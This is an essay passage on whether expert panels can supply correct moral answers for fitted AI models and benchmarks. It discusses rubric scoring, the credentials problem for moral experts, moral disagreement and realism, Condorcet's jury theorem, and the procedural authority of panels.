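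Grading reasons in this way removes the disagreement caused by vague questions and by raters overlooking something. Stable differences remain, but they move into the list of criteria and their weights, where they are easier to handle. Unlike an average rating, weighted criteria let anyone rescore the answers with different weights without collecting new ratings. Designers can also ask many experts for their weights and publish the resulting range of scores.

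High agreement on whether answers meet a rubric's criteria can make a score look like the consensus of a profession, even when one expert and a reviewer chose the criteria. A rubric can also give a judgement extra weight without anyone choosing to. The psychiatrists' ratings for the severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.91, so adding up the eight scales would count nearly the same judgement twice.

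Designers can avoid presenting one standard as everyone's by keeping the standards separate. Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts declare their approach before they start, so that each rating stays linked to the standard behind it. *MOREBENCH* has a companion set of 150 dilemmas that separates standards by philosophical theory. The experts wrote the criteria for each dilemma from within one theory, such as Kantian ethics or utilitarianism, so a score shows how well a model reasons within that theory without implying that the theory is right.

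Someone still has to decide which standard a working system should follow. A crisis hotline can choose the psychiatrists whose approach suits its callers, but the developer of a general chatbot can't, because any given user may be just curious about coping strategies or in immediate danger.

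## Whether matching experts can show that an answer is correct

A developer could reasonably set one standard for every user if some people were more reliable than others on moral questions and the developer could identify them. Philosophers dispute both conditions.

### The case for moral expertise

In the mid-twentieth century, several leading British philosophers denied that studying ethics makes anyone an expert on right and wrong. A. J. Ayer held that moral judgements express attitudes and cannot be true or false, and that it is a mistake to look to moral philosophers for guidance. Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing right from wrong involves caring about the difference, so it is not really a kind of knowledge.

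Singer (1972), in *Moral Experts*, replied that caring is not enough when values conflict. If a wealthy man overpays you, honesty favours telling him and charity may favour giving the money to famine relief. Singer's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Answering a hard moral question well takes relevant facts, clear concepts, good arguments and a guard against one's own bias.
2. People who know moral philosophy and have ample time to gather facts and think are better placed to do all this.
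3. Such people will therefore reach soundly based conclusions more often than others.

Singer's premises are plausible, but his conclusion is weaker than it looks, because a judgement can follow from good information and careful reasoning and still be wrong if the person started from the wrong weights. The hospital's harm-first and wishes-first doctors could all satisfy his conditions and still disagree. His argument gives designers a reason to provide raters with full information and plenty of time, which short online surveys rarely do, but much less reason to trust the principle weights fitted to the raters' answers.

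Singer later listed five marks of a moral expert: logical skill, a grasp of moral concepts, knowledge of the main ethical theories, knowledge of the relevant facts, and time to reflect. In *Sarah McGrath*, a podcast interview by Pierson and Gibert, the philosopher Sarah McGrath objects that undergraduates who paid attention in an introductory course would qualify. She adds that philosophy professors who meet all five criteria still contradict one another, so some of them must be wrong.

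Philosophers have also defended their own judgements by analogy with physicists. As Rini describes the argument in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, lay people's mistakes about physics do not discredit physicists, so lay people's unreliable moral intuitions should not discredit philosophers. The order effects that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in philosophers count against this defence, at least for verdicts on unfamiliar cases.

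"Moral expert" can also mean several things. Watson and Guidry-Grimes (2018), in *Moral Expertise*, distinguish knowing moral philosophy, living a good life, and helping other people make better moral decisions. A hospital wants only the last of these from an adviser, and it also takes familiarity with the ward. A panel of experienced doctors has part of what this requires, while people with philosophy degrees have shown that they know moral philosophy.

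David Archard doubts that philosophers have any special moral knowledge to offer. In *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts* (2011), he rejects both disagreement and the difficulty of identifying experts as grounds for scepticism. His own reason is that moral philosophers build their theories on common-sense morality, which everyone already knows. This reason seems insufficient, because a mathematician can start from sums that anyone who can add knows and derive results that most people never see. But mathematicians can check those results with a proof, and Archard's argument is harder to answer where no such check exists.

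### The credentials problem

McGrath thinks that moral questions have objectively correct answers and that some people could be better at finding them. The difficulty is recognising these people. Cosker-Rowland (2019), in *Companions in Guilt Arguments in the Epistemology of Moral Disagreement*, sets out the argument from McGrath's 2008 paper:

1. To recognise people as experts on a subject, we need an independent check that they are more reliable than most, and the check must not itself be seriously controversial.
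2. We have no such check on answers to controversial moral questions.
3. We therefore cannot recognise experts on those questions.

People can test a weather forecaster by looking outside, or a cobbler by wearing the shoes, without being able to forecast or make shoes themselves. But to choose between Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, they have to rely on their own moral judgement. If it is poor, they will tend to pick advisers who share its faults. People with excellent judgement can pick well but hardly need to, because experts "don't need the expertise of other experts" (Michael Cholbi, quoted by Watson and Guidry-Grimes).

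Philosophers call the difficulty of identifying moral experts the credentials problem, and designers face it whenever they recruit a panel by degree or job. A doctorate shows that someone knows the arguments, and a military career shows experience, but neither provides a track record of correct moral judgements. Statistical methods that give more weight to raters who agree with the others don't provide one either, because they check the raters only against each other.

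Jason Decker and Daniel Groll object that the argument would rule out too much. Some pastors believe that the earth is under 10,000 years old and that God planted the fossils. They therefore dispute the evidence we would use to check evolutionary biologists' claims, and by McGrath's standard we could not tell which group are the experts. Cosker-Rowland replies that we may prefer the theory that requires fewer new kinds of things, a rule that even the pastors' side accepts. This favours the biologists, whose theory doesn't require a supernatural being who plants evidence. But the rule doesn't help the hospital choose between its two groups of doctors, because neither group believes in a kind of thing that the other doesn't.

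### What designers can check

Designers can at least check whether experts reason consistently. In *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism* (2015), Singer describes much of his own work as exposing inconsistency. For example, most people think it would be seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, but they do not condemn people who decline to save a distant child at a similar cost. Singer admits that someone can restore consistency either by giving more to distant children or by deciding that it is acceptable to leave the child in the pond.

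The military survey would have allowed a simple check of this kind. Its six scenarios set each of four principles against each of the others once, so an expert who preferred one of the two actions in every scenario could give 64 different sets of answers. Only 24 of these match a ranking of the four principles. Someone who tossed a coin in every scenario would pass this test 37.5% of the time, so a useful version would need more scenarios. An expert who failed would not necessarily be confused, because they may have responded to details that the designers did not code. Passing would not show that an expert's answers were correct, because someone with a consistent ranking that put civilian harm last would also pass.

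Another reply to the credentials problem is that some moral answers are beyond serious dispute. Watson and Guidry-Grimes mention that slavery is wrong and that parents must feed their children. According to *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics*, clinical ethicists also agree on more specialised answers, such as that patients with the capacity to decide may refuse all treatment, and that a surrogate should speak for the patient. Since nobody seriously disputes these answers, they meet McGrath's condition for an independent check, and a designer could exclude raters who get them wrong.

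Such a test would remove careless and badly misguided raters but do little to rank the rest. All five of the hospital's doctors would pass the test on cases A and D, and it could not show whose judgement to trust on B and C. The Andersons' premise that machines should decide only where ethicists agree avoids this difficulty by limiting machines to the easy questions.

A track record is slightly better evidence. McGrath suggests that if you have repeatedly come to agree with a friend after further thought, you have some reason to trust the friend on what you still dispute. Pierson and Gibert ask whether this also applies to whole traditions, since the utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill were ahead of their time on animals and on women. McGrath accepts that such a record counts in favour of utilitarianism, but adds that it needs to be compared with the records of rival traditions.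 The comparison also uses today's moral opinions as the standard, so it favours traditions that anticipated them.

Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, argues that nobody can be a moral expert without knowing moral theory. If that means knowing which theory is correct, recruiting a panel becomes even harder, because the designer would have to settle a dispute that has divided philosophers for centuries. *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics* argues instead that a clinical ethicist's competence does not depend on this debate.

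### What a 47/35/18 split shows

The scores in the military survey imply that, on average, 47% of the experts preferred action B, 35% preferred A and 18% preferred neither. People often infer from splits like this that there is no correct answer. Greene, Dhurandhar and Shmueli (2022) suggest more cautiously in *Atomist or Holist?* that, since we expect experts in science to converge on key facts, the failure of experts to do so in ethics could be a sign that objective ethical knowledge is not available.

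Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, examines several versions of the argument from moral disagreement against realism, the view that some moral truths are objective. In the simplest version, the absence of truth is supposed to follow directly from disagreement, but it does not. Ancient Greeks thought slavery permissible and we do not, but we would expect this if they were mistaken. It may seem arrogant to call them mistaken, but Enoch replies that arrogance is at most a reason for tact and gives no evidence that both sides are right.

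A better version treats disagreement as something to explain:

1. People disagree deeply and widely about morality.
2. The best explanation is that their moral opinions reflect their cultures and ways of life, and not an independent moral reality.
3. Their moral opinions therefore probably do not reflect such a reality.

The second premise is the weak one for expert panels, because splits have several other known causes. Random error made up roughly two-fifths of the disagreement in the hardest kidney choices. Experts may also disagree about the facts, and *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics* notes that many cases of ethical uncertainty come down to clinical questions, such as whether a patient is in pain. Either cause can split experts on a question that has a correct answer. The argument would be stronger if the split persisted after designers had removed such causes, though a realist could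 still say that the question is hard. Enoch concludes that disagreement by itself has almost no weight against realism.

A realist who thinks the military dilemma has a single correct answer must accept that most of the panel got it wrong. If B is right, 53% of the experts were mistaken. If A is right, 65% were, and if the two actions are equally bad, 82% were.

Relativists deny that the experts have to be in conflict. Individual relativists think a moral claim is true or false relative to the speaker's own values, so all of the experts could be right. In that case, a commander has no reason to consult a model fitted to other people's values. Cultural relativists think the answer depends on the code a society accepts. The panel is then evidence about its own society's code, and American and Israeli officers may each be right by their own society's code. A 47/35/18 split within one society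 would mean that the code is unsettled or that many members have misread it. Relativism explains the split easily, but it has trouble explaining why the experts would think they were contradicting one another. Enoch notes that moral disagreement typically feels like a dispute about an objective fact.

Pluralists hold that there are several basic values, such as autonomy and welfare, none of which reduces to the others. Pluralism alone does not make several answers permissible. W. D. Ross, a pluralist, thought that one duty usually outweighs the rest in a particular case. But if some values have no common scale, there may be cases in which neither action is required and a decent commander could choose either. The experts who preferred A and those who preferred B would then have made no mistake, unless they also thought the other choice was wrong. Realists can agree, because Enoch's realism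 requires only that some moral questions have objective answers.

The survey asked experts which action was preferable, not whether the other was permissible, so it cannot show how many would accept the pluralist's description. Designers could easily add the second question. If most of those who chose B also said that A was permissible, the panel would agree on an important point despite its split over which action was better. A model could then report that both actions are permissible instead of recommending one, though the experts could be wrong about that too.

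### What a dissenting expert should do

According to conciliationism, a position in the theory of knowledge, the 35% who chose A should become less confident when they learn how the others answered. In McGrath's example, you think your train leaves at a quarter past and a friend thinks it leaves at half past. You do not know when it leaves unless you have a reason, independent of the dispute, to think your friend is the one who has made the mistake. Knowing that your friend used an old timetable counts as such a reason, but remembering that you saw "quarter past" on the timetable does not.

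McGrath applies this rule to controversial moral questions, arguing that our answers do not amount to knowledge because we usually have no independent reason to think that our opponents are the ones in error. There are exceptions when nearly everyone agrees with us or when the recognised experts do. Neither exception applies to members of a divided expert panel, even those in the largest group, who chose B, because 53% of the experts disagree with them.

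Critics reject the claim that opponents in moral disputes are equally well placed to judge. King (2011), in *McGrath on Moral Knowledge*, argues that McGrath's key premise is poorly supported and probably false. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, also challenges McGrath, arguing that some disputed moral beliefs have an epistemic advantage over their rivals. On a panel, an expert might discover that colleagues had overlooked the danger of nuclear escalation or stood to gain from one of the options. Either discovery would be a good reason for the expert to keep their view, but finding their own argument more convincing would not, because their colleagues feel the same about theirs.

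Even if conciliationism is right, it doesn't follow that dissenters should change the answer they give to a survey. If every expert moved towards the group before answering, their answers would mostly repeat one another, and the designer would learn less from them. Experts can report their own judgement and separately say how confident they are after hearing the others. Anyone who has to act must likewise choose despite their doubts, as a doctor must when unsure whether to operate.

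### When a majority is evidence of the truth

The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, proved the result that best supports trusting a majority. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and the raters are equally able. If each rater is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, then the majority of an odd-sized panel is more likely to be right than any single rater. As the panel grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100%. If each rater is more likely to be wrong, that chance approaches zero. With three or more possible answers, the most common answer's chance of being correct also approaches 100% as the panel grows, as long as each rater is more likely to give the correct answer than any particular wrong one.

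Shared training can break the result even when raters are good on average. Suppose each expert is right 60% of the time. In one panel, the experts make independent errors. In the other, they all learned the same doctrine. In three-quarters of cases it points them the right way, and each has a 70% chance of being right. In the remaining quarter it misleads them, and each has only a 30% chance. The average is still 60%, but the majorities perform very differently:

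| Panel size | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 67% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% |
| 1,001 | almost 100% | 75% |

The second panel can never do better than the doctrine. We also can't identify the misleading cases from the votes, because a large panel splits about 70 to 30 whether the majority is right, as in the good cases, or wrong, as in the misleading ones.

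Trained people sometimes make the same mistake. In 1990 the columnist Marilyn vos Savant answered a puzzle about a game show in which a car is behind one of three doors. After the contestant picks a door, the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat. Vos Savant correctly advised switching to the remaining door. Professors and people with doctorates in mathematics wrote in to say she was wrong, and the controversy died down only after about 1,000 school experiments confirmed that switching improves the odds. Experts could also share an error about how much civilian harm should count, but no experiment could expose it.

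Which action the military split supports depends on assumptions about the experts. In a scenario that divided 86 experts 47/35/18, B would get about 40 votes and A about 30. Suppose that one of the two actions is right, that each is equally likely beforehand to be the right one, and that the right answer attracts 47% of independent experts while the wrong one attracts 35%. The ten extra votes then favour B by (47/35)¹⁰, or about 19 to 1, which makes B 95% likely to be right. But if such dilemmas tend to mislead experts, so that the wrong answer attracts the 47%, the same votes favour A by 19 to 1. To choose between these assumptions, the designer needs to know whether the experts are reliable, which is the credentials problem again. And if the experts fall into a few camps with shared weights, the ten votes are much weaker evidence than ten independent votes would be.

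The theorem also gives no support to latent-class models that treat a group's share of the population as the chance that its moral view is right. Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don't Know*, start from a formula for acting under moral uncertainty, which scores an action by averaging its value under each moral theory:

W(a) = Σ C(t) × W_t(a).

Here W_t(a) is the value of action a according to theory t, and C(t) is the decision-maker's confidence that t is correct. They then replace C(t) with the share of the population that holds t. But by Condorcet's reasoning, the same share could support near-certainty that t is correct or near-certainty that it is wrong. The replacement makes more sense as a way to give each group influence in proportion to its size, which is also closer to their stated aim of capturing the variety of moral views in society.

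### When experts diverge too much to advise

De Wijze, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan argue in *In Bello Proportionality* that, whatever the truth about proportionality, experts who disagree so widely about how many civilian deaths an attack may permissibly cause are poorly placed to guide anyone in real life. The advice a commander received would depend heavily on which expert they consulted.

The argument is strong for numerical limits but weaker for ranking targets, where the experts Statman and colleagues surveyed would mostly agree. One of the experts could still have the right number, but the commander couldn't know which one, so that wouldn't help in practice.

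The article's alternative is to look at proportionality through virtue ethics, which starts from the character and practical wisdom of the person who acts instead of from a formula. The important question might then be whether the commander took the civilians' deaths seriously, looked honestly for a less harmful plan, and resisted the wish for revenge. Experts may well agree more about these things than about numbers.

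But two humane and conscientious commanders could still set very different limits, and the lawyer who has to approve tomorrow's attack needs to know whether 200 deaths are too many. Virtue ethics also has its own credentials problem. Aristotle's moral expert is the *phronimos*, a person of practical wisdom who recognises the right thing to do in each situation, and we would need a way to identify one. Designers who took this approach would also have to collect different data, such as a panel's ratings of how commanders reached their decisions. A model fitted to those ratings would assess decision-makers, not determine which attack to approve.

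### Authority from a fair procedure

Courts and committees often settle questions without proving that they have the right answer. A panel's verdict might have authority in the same way, because of how the panel reached it. The argument goes like this:

1. A hospital or an army sometimes has to act on one answer although reasonable people disagree.
2. When that happens, the people involved have good reason to accept the result of a fair procedure, even if they think it is mistaken.
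3. A properly constituted panel follows a fair procedure.
4. They therefore have good reason to accept its verdict.

Watson and Guidry-Grimes distinguish epistemic authority, which gives people a reason to believe what an expert says, from political authority, which involves a right to command. A procedural defence needs the panel to have something like political authority. Because the defence does not involve claiming that the verdict is true, it avoids the credentials problem, but it also cannot support a designer who says that a model gives the correct answer.

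The voting rule can also determine the result. If 47% prefer B, 35% prefer A and 18% prefer neither, B wins under a rule that picks the most popular answer, but no answer wins under a rule that requires more than half the votes. In a run-off between A and B, the 18% would decide the result, and B would need just over a sixth of their votes. People who disagree about the dilemma may disagree about the voting rule for the same reasons, especially once they can see which rule favours their side.

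It is also unclear why such a panel should consist of experts. If its authority comes from fairness, then patients, soldiers and civilians in the target area have a strong claim to be represented, because their lives depend on the results. A designer who answers that experts have better judgement is relying on the epistemic argument again. On a mixed panel, experts could supply the facts and test the arguments while the people affected vote, but someone would still have to decide how many seats each group gets.

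A fair procedure does not help if the panel cannot make the judgement it was asked to make. In 1940 the philosopher C. D. Broad wrote about the tribunals that decided which men in England had a genuine conscientious objection to military service. According to Singer, Broad thought it almost impossible to judge rationally whether another person's action is conscientious, and saw this as a strong reason not to have tribunals at all. A defender of procedures can reply that somebody had to decide. That is often true in hospitals, but in other cases a panel could leave the decision to the patient.

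The panels behind most fitted models have a weaker claim to procedural authority than a tribunal. In a typical survey, raters answer alone, hear no objections and never learn what the others think. Answering privately helps keep their errors independent, as Condorcet's theorem requires, but a fair hearing usually requires people to listen to one another and sometimes change their minds. Designers can get some of both benefits by collecting private answers before a discussion and new answers after it, as long as they keep the two sets separate.

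A model adds a further step by predicting what the panel would say about a case the panel has never considered. An accurate forecast that a jury would convict does not make a defendant guilty in law, because no jury has heard the evidence. If a hospital voted to adopt a model's recommendations as its policy, their authority would come from that vote and not from the panel.

Responsibility does not pass to the raters either. The philosopher Christopher Cowley, whom Watson and Guidry-Grimes discuss, argues that people can shift blame onto a dentist or a mapmaker whose advice they followed, but not onto a moral adviser. If Cowley is right, a commander who approves an attack because a model predicts that 70% of experts would approve it still has to defend the attack itself, and cannot do so by citing the prediction.
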